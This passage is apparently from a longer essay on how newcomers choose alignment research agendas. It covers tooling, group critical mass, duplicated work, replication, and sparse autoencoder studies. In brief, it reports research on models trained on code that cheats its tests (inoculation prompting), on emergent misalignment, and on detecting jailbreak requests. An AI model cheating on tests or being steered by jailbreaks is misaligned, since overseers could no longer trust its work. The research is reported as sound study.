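Large agendas also have enough users to justify having someone look after a single tool. David Chanin maintains SAELens, a library for training SAEs. Michael Hanna works on circuit-tracer, which maps the features that contribute to a model's output, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman works on nnsight. They connected the two tools, which made circuit-tracer usable with almost any language model and allowed Neuronpedia to offer it for Gemma 3.

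When more people work on an agenda, its tools also depend less on any one of them. TransformerLens's previous maintainer needed to step back before version 3.0 was finished. Larson, a software engineer who had started contributing only the previous autumn, took over in February 2026 and released the new version two months later. An agenda with five people might not have had anyone to take over.

Errors are easier to find when several tools do the same job. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, software for running models and reading their activations. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found multiple mistakes in the other tools. Users of those tools might otherwise have published wrong results.

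Papers benefit less from a crowd than software does. If each researcher writes one paper a year and reads twenty by colleagues, the average paper gets twenty readers whether the agenda has 40 researchers or 400. In an agenda with five researchers, it gets at most four. But a tool's users can keep growing with the number of researchers, and each of them may find and report bugs.

### What a toolmaker adds

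If a tool makes everyone in an agenda 2% more productive, n people can do the work of 1.02n. Under logarithmic returns, the agenda's total value rises from k ln n to k ln(1.02n). The increase is k ln 1.02, or about 0.02k, regardless of how many people work on the agenda.

Crowding lowers the value of an ordinary entrant without lowering that of a toolmaker. An ordinary entrant adds about k/n, which is 0.01k in an agenda of 100 and 0.1k in an agenda of ten, while the tool adds about 0.02k in either. The tool is therefore worth two ordinary entrants in the larger agenda and a fifth of one in the smaller.

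The break-even point is 50 people, and it is about the same for any smooth returns curve, because making n people 2% more productive is like adding 0.02n people. Only the claim that the toolmaker adds the same amount in agendas of any size depends on the logarithmic curve. With square-root returns, she would add about three times as much in an agenda of 100 as in an equally promising agenda of ten.

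A 2% gain is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it means saving the agenda's researchers an average of 48 minutes each in a 40-hour week. If only one in ten uses the tool, each user has to save eight hours a week. Time spent learning the tool or switching to a new version has to be subtracted from the savings, as does any time an existing tool would have saved. TransformerLens, nnsight and interp-engine already overlap, so another general library would have to be substantially better than all three. Whether an agenda is too crowded for a toolmaker therefore depends on how many other toolmakers it has, not on how many researchers.

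AI models are also making tools cheaper to write. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt. Larson is working on a way to have Anthropic's Claude draft adapters for new models. If each user could generate a program in an afternoon, writing it for them saves each of them only an afternoon. Checking its outputs against other software, maintaining it as models change and paying to host large models are harder to replace, so someone who wants to make tools would do better to concentrate on those.

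Some tools open up new questions instead of making the old ones faster to answer. Such tools raise k, the measure of how promising the agenda is, which benefits everyone working on it. If a tool raises k by 2%, it adds 0.02k ln n, which is twice as much with 100 researchers as with ten.

| What joins the agenda | Value added with 10 researchers | Value added with 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary entrant | 0.1k | 0.01k |
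| A tool that makes everyone 2% more productive | 0.02k | 0.02k |
| A tool that raises k by 2% | 0.046k | 0.092k |

NDIF is probably a tool of this kind for people who could not otherwise run a model with 405 billion parameters. Gemma Scope may be another. Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling research on why models make up facts, how to find hidden knowledge in a model and how to train safer models. This is the developer's own account, and some of the research might have happened with other SAEs. The case for Gemma Scope 2 is stronger for behaviours that appear only in larger models, because outsiders could rarely afford to train SAEs for those models.

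The distinction also matters to newcomers who don't plan to make tools. Under logarithmic returns, a tool that speeds everyone up doesn't change what the next ordinary entrant adds. She works 2% faster, but so did everyone before her, and the remaining questions take 2% more work, so her contribution is still k/n. It rises only if the tool raises k, if returns diminish more slowly than a logarithm, or if the tool helps her more than it helps others. The last condition can hold when companies release software that their own researchers were already using.

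For some years after a tool appears, though, newcomers gain from it, because earlier researchers worked without it and left questions that are now easy. Suppose an agenda has 75 researchers and 300 researcher-years of past work, and its value depends on the logarithm of total work so far. If a tool doubles everyone's speed, a newcomer's work in the first year adds about two-thirds more than it would without the tool. By the tenth year, the gain would be only about a sixth, because the others would have used up the easy questions sooner.

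Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Welcome to the J-Space* that Neuronpedia added ten more models to its Jacobian lens pages within days of the launch and offered ready-made lenses for 36 models. Trying the method on another small model would have been a natural first project for a newcomer, but much of that work was already done that week. The team asked for help with larger models and other model families, so people with more computing power could still contribute.

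### Critical mass in university research groups

The points about tools, specialists and readers all suggest that an agenda can be too small to work well, as on the S-shaped returns curve, but they don't establish the minimum size. Kenna and Berche (2010) tried to measure this for university research groups in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*. They used the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels graded each group's research on originality, significance and rigour. They combined the grades into a single quality score, using the weights that determined each university's funding, and compared it with group size.

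In most subjects, quality per person rose with group size and then levelled off. Kenna and Berche attribute this to the number of colleagues each person can talk to. Every new member of a small group can work with everyone already there. Beyond an upper threshold, nobody can keep up with all the others, so the group breaks into subgroups and further growth helps much less.

They calculated the lower threshold, which they call the critical mass, from the upper one, C. Suppose that quality per head is a + bN in a group of N people up to size C, and a + bC in any larger group. One more person then adds about a + 2bN to the total quality of a group below C, and a + bC to that of a group above it. The two are equal when N is half of C, so the critical mass is C/2. A new researcher adds more by joining a group larger than C than by joining one below the critical mass.

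| Subject | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or less | 4 or less |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| Biology | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Physics | 12.7 | 25.4 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| Computer science | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11.3, 32.5 or 49.1 |

Of these subjects, computer science is the closest to most alignment work, but three different thresholds fitted its data about equally well. Kenna and Berche suspect that computer science is really several disciplines with different ways of working. A newcomer estimating a critical mass for alignment could justify any figure from about 6 to 25.

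Above the upper threshold, quality per head showed no clear further rise in 16 subjects and kept rising in eight. On Kenna and Berche's simple model, a new person in a large group therefore adds about as much as its average member, which is much more than under logarithmic returns. Someone who joins a group just below the upper threshold adds up to twice as much as in a large group, so Kenna and Berche recommend supporting medium-sized groups. But the grades don't show whether another group would soon have produced the same result, so they may miss much of the harm from crowding.

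These groups were university departments or parts of them, whose members share teaching, administration and equipment. An alignment agenda is usually spread over several organisations. An agenda with 75 researchers could consist of 25 teams of three, all below the physics threshold, while one with 15 could be a single team well above it. If the benefit of size comes from talking to colleagues, the thresholds apply to the people a newcomer will work with each week, so she may do better in a team of ten on a small agenda than alone on a large one.

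Quality may also cause size, because good groups attract people and money. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main cause. If it were, they argue, quality would keep rising with size until it reached its maximum, and the relationship would not bend earlier. I don't find this convincing, since a successful department can stop growing when it runs out of offices or students, and the benefits of a good reputation can level off. Following the same groups as they grew and shrank would be a better test than a single round of grades.

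Other evidence is mixed. French assessments showed a similar relationship between size and quality, but they combined too many teams to reveal a threshold. *Academic research groups* (2015) defends the same model but reports that several analyses based on citation counts found no evidence of critical mass.

### How to tell whether an agenda is too small

A newcomer has no reliable number to compare against, so she has to look at how an agenda works. She could ask the last two people who joined how they spent their first three months. If both wrote basic software that the next person will have to write again, the agenda still lacks shared tools. A small agenda may avoid this problem by borrowing tools from other fields. Researchers in hyperstition studies, for example, can use the same training software as the rest of machine learning.

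She can also read two papers on the same question and see whether they used a common test. If they didn't, a third paper may be as hard to compare as the first two. It is a bad sign if nobody outside the original team has used its method or found a mistake in its work, and a worse one if a project stopped when one person left. If the agenda has grown, she can check whether useful results grew faster than the number of researchers, although with only five researchers, a single good paper can make it look as if they did.

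All of these signs also appear in agendas that are small because their ideas don't work. To tell the difference, she can ask the people involved what they would need to make faster progress. A specific answer, such as a dataset or a benchmark that one person could build in a year, is encouraging. In an agenda of five people, a tool that doubled everyone's productivity would add 0.69k under logarithmic returns, nearly four times as much as an ordinary entrant. If nobody can name anything that more people would make possible, a lack of people probably isn't holding the agenda back.

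## Duplicated work and diminishing returns in large fields

Good tools and helpful colleagues make each attempt at a question easier, but they don't stop twenty people from making the same attempt. Duplicated work adds no information, unlike deliberate repetition to check whether a finding holds. When duplication is common, a newcomer can work hard for a year in a thriving agenda and make little difference to its progress.

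### Repeated attempts at one question

Suppose that n people are already trying to answer a question, that each has a chance p of succeeding, and that their chances are independent. Another person with the same chance makes the difference only if she succeeds and everyone else fails. The probability of that is

p(1 − p)^n

| Attempts already under way | Added by one more if p = 0.1 | Added by one more if p = 0.01 |
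|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.0095 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0082 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 |

After twenty attempts, another attempt at the easier question is worth 88% less than the first, while another at the harder question is worth only 18% less. If the two answers are worth the same, the harder question becomes the better choice once 25 people are working on each. When n people are already trying, one more attempt adds the most if each attempt's chance of success, p, is 1/(n + 1), which is about 5% for twenty people.

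Beginners may still add more by working on an easier question. A newcomer whose own chance of success is q adds q(1 − p)^n to the chance that someone succeeds. Suppose she has a 5% chance on the easier question but, because she lacks experience, only a 0.1% chance on the harder one. With twenty others working on each, she still adds about seven times as much on the easier one.

The formula applies to attempts whose outcomes she doesn't know yet. If she learns that all twenty have failed, and each was an independent try with a 10% chance, her own chance is still 10%. But twenty failures would be surprising at those odds, so she should suspect that the question is harder than it looked or that the other attempts shared a problem.

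People in the same agenda often do share a weakness, since they learn from the same tutorials, use the same software and start from the same assumptions. Suppose everyone working on a question relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding if it is true. The first attempt then has a 1% chance of success, the same as an attempt at the hard question in the table. But after twenty attempts, one more adds only 0.0012 to the chance that someone succeeds, compared with 0.0082 when the attempts are independent. If the assumption is true, somebody has probably found the answer already, and if it is false, the next attempt will fail too. A person with a 1% chance who doesn't rely on the assumption would add 0.0091, more than seven times as much as one who does.

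A question's difficulty therefore protects a newcomer from crowding only if other people's attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Their failures help her in one situation, when the problem has a single right approach and nobody knows in advance which it is. Dasgupta and Maskin note that some problems in basic research are like this. In such cases, each approach that fails makes the remaining ones more likely to work.

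She can only benefit from those failures if she hears about them. Historians have recorded many cases of several people making the same discovery independently, but Dasgupta and Maskin point out that unsuccessful attempts usually leave no record, so these cases understate how much effort people duplicate. An alignment researcher who spends three months on an idea and drops it may never write it up, so the next person to have the idea may not know that anyone has tried it.

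### Attention in large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) is the largest study of how research changes as fields grow. It covers 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compares years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

Large fields may have trouble taking up new ideas, for two reasons. Readers who can't keep up with new papers may judge each one by how it relates to famous papers, which encourages authors to stay close to those. New ideas also compete for attention, which may prevent any of them from spreading through the whole field.

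The citations fit this account. When a field published 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74. Chu and Evans also classed a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. They estimated that 49% of papers were disruptive when a field published 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

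Older fields tend to be larger, and their central ideas might settle with age regardless of size. Chu and Evans still found an effect of size after accounting for time, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. A stable list of famous papers could also mean that the field has found a sound basis to build on rather than stagnated.

Alignment is near the small end of their range. The classification of conference papers mentioned earlier found at least 954 safety papers for 2026, and preprints and blog posts would add to that. At 21% growth a year, output would take about 12 years to rise from 1,000 papers to 10,000. On these figures, alignment as a whole is probably still too small for the worst of these effects, and a single agenda with 75 researchers certainly is.

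However, alignment papers compete for reviewers and readers with all other machine learning papers, which are far more numerous. A paper from a tiny agenda faces the same competition and may have fewer colleagues to notice it, so the study gives little support to avoiding a crowded alignment agenda in particular.

### An influx of mathematicians

More troubling evidence comes from *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012), which uses the emigration of Soviet mathematicians to estimate how new arrivals affect the people already in a field. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and specialised in different subjects. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

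They followed 29,392 mathematicians who had mainly worked in America. Some specialised in subjects that were popular in the Soviet Union, such as differential equations, and suddenly had many new colleagues. Others worked in subjects like statistics, where few Soviet mathematicians had published. None had chosen a specialty with the influx in mind, so a change in one group relative to the other is reasonably good evidence of the influx's effect.

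Borjas and Doran estimated that an American mathematician whose mix of subjects perfectly matched the Soviet mix published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose mix was unrelated to it. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in those years. Those with the most overlap also wrote fewer highly cited papers. Those among them who coauthored with an émigré showed no clear change, but they may have been unusual to begin with.

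The newcomers were exceptionally productive, averaging 27.2 papers each over the same period, but their papers only roughly replaced the ones the Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. If an alignment agenda worked the same way, a newcomer's marginal value could be close to zero even if she were four times as productive as her colleagues.

Borjas and Doran favour the explanation that jobs, money and readers' attention were all limited. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Harvard's president and mathematics chair asked 54 foundations to help pay for the new arrivals, and all of them refused. The influx most harmed people with less than ten years' experience, who became much more likely to stop publishing.

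Whether this would happen in alignment depends on what is scarce there. The influx into alignment is proportionally larger. Soviet émigrés wrote about 12% of American papers in the most Soviet-dominated subjects by the end of the period, while even 500 new alignment researchers in a year would equal about 80% of the 620 people in the organisation count. But alignment organisations have been growing by about a fifth each year, unlike mathematics departments in the 1990s, and researchers can publish on a forum or as a preprint without waiting for space in a journal.

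A newcomer can ask whether the number of posts is fixed. If an agenda has three employers and none can add posts, the mathematicians' experience is a serious warning, and her arrival may mainly affect who gets a post. The warning is much weaker if those employers are creating posts as fast as they find good candidates. Scarce supervision or computing power could cause the same problem even when money is plentiful.

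### Races and haste

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines how much the slower team loses when two teams are close to the same result. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication, so the upload dates show when two teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other.

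Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The losing team's project was 2.6% less likely to be published, and its paper received 21% fewer citations, though it still got 44% of the two papers' combined total. The losing scientists' later papers also received 20% fewer citations, and the penalty was larger for novices.

These figures measure credit rather than knowledge. The loser of a race gets 44% of the credit for a structure the world would have had anyway, which is a reason for caution for anyone trying to do the most good. The penalty for losing is too small to deter researchers from duplicating work.

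Competition also affects how carefully people work. A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts that researchers knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures near the top of this ranking were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, and researchers finished them more than two months faster. By objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

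To check whether important proteins are simply harder to work with, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who had less reason to care about publishing first. Among these groups, quality fell less as a structure's promise rose. In their separate survey experiment, researchers in several fields planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive.

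Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment to do so. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, based on about $120,000 per structure.

The survey suggests that alignment researchers would be tempted to rush too, though the size of the effect could be quite different. A protein has one correct structure, whereas two teams studying deception in language models will rarely ask exactly the same question. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive. Alignment researchers share more of their work early, so they have a chance to notice a competitor before both have finished. Rerunning an experiment on a small open model costs far less than $120,000, but a developer might rely on a hasty result about a safety method before anybody reruns the experiment.

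### The sparse autoencoder variants of 2024 and 2025

Alignment researchers have proposed many designs for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), most of which address different problems, though critics of crowding can cite them as duplicated work. Judging by their titles, about ten of the 43 outputs on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's sparse coding page propose a new way to train an SAE or a replacement for one.

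Early SAEs kept most of their entries at zero in one of two ways, and *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* describes the drawbacks of both. The L1 penalty on active entries makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present. TopK allows the same number of active entries for every input, however complicated. BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing the total for a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more entries than a simple one.

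*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE tends to break general features into specific ones as it grows. A feature for punctuation, for instance, might stop responding to commas once commas have a feature of their own. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent this. They contain nested sets of features, and each smaller set has to reconstruct the activations without the larger ones, which encourages the SAE to keep general features.

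Other designs in the list have further aims. Feature-aligned SAEs are trained together so that they learn similar features, specialized SAEs concentrate on rare concepts, and binary sparse coding reduces each entry to on or off. None of these is a copy of BatchTopK. BatchTopK and the Matryoshka paper have the same first author, Bart Bussmann, so presumably neither duplicates the other.

Follow-up papers can also add information. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) asked whether researchers who need SAEs of several sizes could train one ordinary SAE and prune it instead of training a Matryoshka SAE. They found that the importance of an ordinary SAE's features follows a power law, so a few features matter much more than the rest. The paper introduces no new design, but researchers can use its comparison to decide which kind to train.

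A different aim isn't enough to make a design valuable, though. Chanin audited SAEBench and found that even the best of its tests couldn't reliably tell variants of a single design apart, so a new variant might fix a real fault without anyone being able to measure the improvement. All ten designs also rely on the assumption that splitting activations into sparse features will help people understand or control a model. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists several critiques of this assumption, including Google DeepMind's report of negative results on practical tasks. If the assumption is wrong, all ten designs fail together, as in the example of the twenty attempts above.

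Most of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs were not duplicates, but many probably added little to the earlier ones. A newcomer in 2025 could have contributed more by testing whether SAEs did anything useful than by proposing another design.

### Two ideas that several teams had at once

The Matryoshka design is the clearest case of duplication in the list. Noa Nabeshima published a version in 2024, and about a week later Bussmann and two colleagues announced theirs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. The teams had worked independently and chosen the same name.

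Bussmann's team described the coincidence as a natural replication, which is partly right. Two versions with some technical differences both worked, so it was less likely that either result was a fluke. The announcement also included its own tests, in which the new SAEs split and absorbed features much less often and did better at erasing a chosen concept, but had mixed results on other measures. Still, the field already had the basic idea a week earlier, without Bussmann's team. The two teams then worked together, and the 2025 paper lists both Bussmann and Nabeshima as authors.

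A second case came in October 2025, when two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* appeared on the same day (Tan and colleagues, 2025; Wichers and colleagues, 2025). Both deal with training examples that contain something the developer doesn't want a model to learn, such as code that cheats on its tests. The researchers add to each example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The model then tends to learn to cheat on request, and cheats less when nobody asks for it.

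Anthropic's summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues credits Tan and colleagues with the name, so the teams evidently knew of each other before publication. It also mentions concurrent related work by Azarbal and colleagues.

The papers share a central idea, but each contributed something different. Tan and colleagues showed that the method could separate two traits. They trained a model on answers all written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish, and the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They also found that a model inoculated against emergent misalignment still misbehaved when told that it was evil. Wichers and colleagues compared the method with adding a safety instruction only when the model is in use. They also found a way to choose the instruction used in training. Instructions that bring out more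 of the bad behaviour before training tend to work better, although the relationship is noisy.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026), by other researchers, cites that last finding as the reason for measuring how strongly its own instructions brought out the unwanted behaviour. Some did so only weakly, so the team wrote ten rephrasings of one and kept the best. The second paper had therefore added something that was not in the first.

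Two teams using similar designs can make the same mistake, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that part of the effect reported in two earlier papers has another cause. Any extra instruction during training, even an irrelevant one, may teach the model to connect everything it learns with that instruction, so all of its new behaviour weakens once the instruction is gone. The paper tests this by repeating and extending seven experiments from those papers.

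Neither team seems to have lost much credit. A version of *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan and colleagues appeared at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that scientists lose less credit than they fear when another team makes the same discovery.

### Checking for duplication before starting

Before committing to a project, a newcomer should spend a day or two searching for earlier work. She should search for the problem as well as the method, because a new method may have several names or none. She should include preprints and forum posts, since Bussmann's team announced its Matryoshka SAEs on the Alignment Forum months before the joint paper. Checking everything that cites the two or three closest papers will often turn up follow-ups that a keyword search misses.

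A search can't find unpublished work. Someone starting on Matryoshka SAEs a month before Nabeshima's post would have found nothing, as would someone starting on inoculation prompting before October 2025. The only way to learn about such projects is to ask. A researcher could send a short description of her plan to the people who wrote the closest papers and to the mentors of current fellowship projects, and ask whether anyone they know is doing the same thing. She should also ask whether anyone has tried it and given up, and why.

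Suppose a researcher's project would take 26 weeks, and there is a 30% chance that another team is already well advanced on the same work. If a week of asking around would reveal half of these cases, it would save her almost four weeks of duplicated work on average. The saving is smaller if she would have found out partway through anyway, but asking usually takes much less than a week.

Some researchers hesitate to ask others about an idea because they're afraid someone will take it. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists overestimate this risk. Those they surveyed put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when the true figure was about 3%. Alignment researchers may face different odds. But a researcher who mainly wants the question answered loses little if a faster team takes the idea, and she may find a collaborator by asking.

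A researcher considering a project should ask who would do it within six months if she didn't. It helps to write down names rather than rely on a feeling that the area is busy. A group belongs on the list if it has the skills and computing power and the project is an obvious next step from its last paper. If three such groups each have a 20% chance of doing the work, the chance that at least one does is about 49%, assuming they decide independently. Their decisions may not be independent, since a striking new result can lead all three to start the same follow-up in the same week.

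If many others could do the project a researcher has in mind, she can still change it. Many people could run the same experiment on another model, and they may do it within days. She would have fewer competitors if she tested an assumption they all share, or tried a method that would fail for different reasons than theirs. If another team has already started, she can offer to join it or agree with it on which experiments each will run.

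## Checking other people's results

Repeating a study is worthwhile if the result could change what other people do next. In a crowded agenda, dozens of researchers may be about to build on the same finding, and discovering that it is wrong can save far more work than the check takes.

### What a check saves

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true. A newcomer can run a check that comes out positive 80% of the time if the finding is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result raises the probability that the finding is true to 80%, and a negative one lowers it to 20%.

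If others plan to spend 20 researcher-years building on the finding, and will drop it after a negative result, the check saves those years if the finding is false and the check detects that. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so the expected saving is 8 researcher-years. There is also a 10% chance that the finding is true and a misleading negative result makes everyone drop it. If others plan to spend only 2 researcher-years, the expected saving is 0.8. If the check takes her six months, the expected saving is 16 times the time she spends in the first case and 1.6 times in the second.

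A second check of the same quality adds much less. Suppose she runs it only if the first check was positive, and people drop the finding if the second is negative. The second check then prevents waste only when the finding is false, the first check missed this and the second catches it, which has a probability of 8%.

| Researcher-years at stake | Saved by the first check | Saved by the second check |
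|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 8 |

The second check adds another 8 percentage points to the chance of dropping a true finding. If losing a true finding is as bad as wasting the years spent on a false one, this cancels the second check's whole benefit. One positive and one negative result leave the finding 50% likely to be true, as it was at the start. The first check is still worth 6 researcher-years after subtracting the same kind of loss.

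These figures assume that nobody else would have run the check. If the 20 researcher-years are spread evenly over two years, and another team would publish the same check six months later, her check saves only the work done in between, or about 2 researcher-years in expectation. The figures also assume that people act on a negative result. If only half of them do, the saving is halved.

For example, four teams published results between January and March 2025 that cast doubt on what SAEs could do, and each team checked something different.

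### Training the same SAE twice

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find the features a model uses. If they do, training an SAE twice on the same data should give roughly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

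An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as shared if the patterns that trigger the two features and the directions they add to the activations both had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% in larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B.

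Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated place names in legal citations, so they weren't all noise. Someone who searches a single SAE for signs of deception could miss a feature that another training run would have produced.

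Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller SAEs of an older design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK ones. They concluded that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of its true features.

Paulo and Belrose also found a possible flaw in another team's result, which came from matching features between neighbouring layers with the Gemma Scope SAEs. They learned from Google DeepMind that all of those SAEs had started from the same random seed, which probably made the matches look better than they otherwise would have. As with SAEBench, checking a shared tool can matter more than checking a single paper.

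The question is still open enough to attract new work. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) is also about whether SAE features are reproducible.

### Comparing SAEs with random ones

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features are easy to explain. A language model reads passages that activate a feature, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict where else the feature will be active. Good predictions seem to show that the SAE has found something the model being studied learned.

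In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of a similar size and trained SAEs on the result. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control where each word was represented by fresh noise every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

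One possible explanation is that text has structure that a random network preserves. A feature that responds only to a particular word is easy to explain, even if the network does nothing interesting with the word. The features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those from the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. So the SAE features did differ between random and trained models, but the standard score didn't reflect the difference. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its new title locates the problem more precisely.

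A newer study randomised the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that trigger them at random values and trained only the rest. In a third version, the directions could move, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points. These handicapped SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

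| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of explaining features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing what the model recalls | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version could still learn a fair amount, since each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Its scores therefore don't prove that random directions are good enough.

In its other experiment, the team avoided this problem by using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can thus rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them. The fourth design, TopK, found 43% of the features. When all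 the features were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them and the other three designs found almost none.

### Comparing SAEs with stronger baselines

SAEs could still be useful. To test that, researchers have to use them for a task that people want done and compare them with the best alternative method, known as a baseline.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. On 113 such tasks, it compared classifiers that used a few SAE features with classifiers that used the original activations. The features might have an advantage when data is scarce or unreliable, because each is supposed to stand for a meaningful concept.

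The team designed the comparison to imitate the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, they picked the best of five ordinary methods using one set of examples, then measured its accuracy on another. They repeated this with SAE classifiers added to the options. Under normal conditions, they picked an SAE classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE classifiers made no meaningful difference when the team used as few as two training examples or made one class much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers also did worse than an ordinary classifier when many labels were wrong or when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

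At first, SAEs seemed to have other advantages, such as revealing mistakes in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results misled the team several times, and how the advantage disappeared after a serious search for a better baseline. Repeating the experiments exactly would not have revealed the problem, because it would have reproduced the promising results.

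Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 on a task closer to safety, detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some of these users disguise their request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

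SAEs did help in one way, by letting the team see that the harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A classifier could have succeeded just by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

The two studies are not fully independent, so they are weaker evidence than two separate failures would be. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both, and both studies mainly used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their main results on a Llama model with SAEs from another collection.

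### What the probing results can show

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments didn't test the main claims about SAEs. In a discussion below the Google DeepMind report, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary ones. If so, the SAEs' failure in these experiments shows little about whether they find real concepts.

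A negative result can be completely reliable and still be very weak evidence about the claim researchers care about. In the earlier example, a true finding passed the check 80% of the time. Suppose instead that SAEs would beat the baseline 30% of the time if they found real concepts and 20% of the time if they didn't. Failing to beat the baseline would then lower the probability that SAEs find real concepts from 50% to only about 47%.

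A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the decision hadn't depended on probing alone. SAEs had failed at several practical tasks, their known defects were accumulating, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. The large gap between SAEs and linear probes also mattered because it suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to change their minds.

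That reply makes the decision easier to defend. Each failure was weak evidence, but if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find a task where they clearly beat simpler methods. Before starting a check, a newcomer should ask people who believe the finding what result would change their minds. If they say no result would, she should find a better test.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

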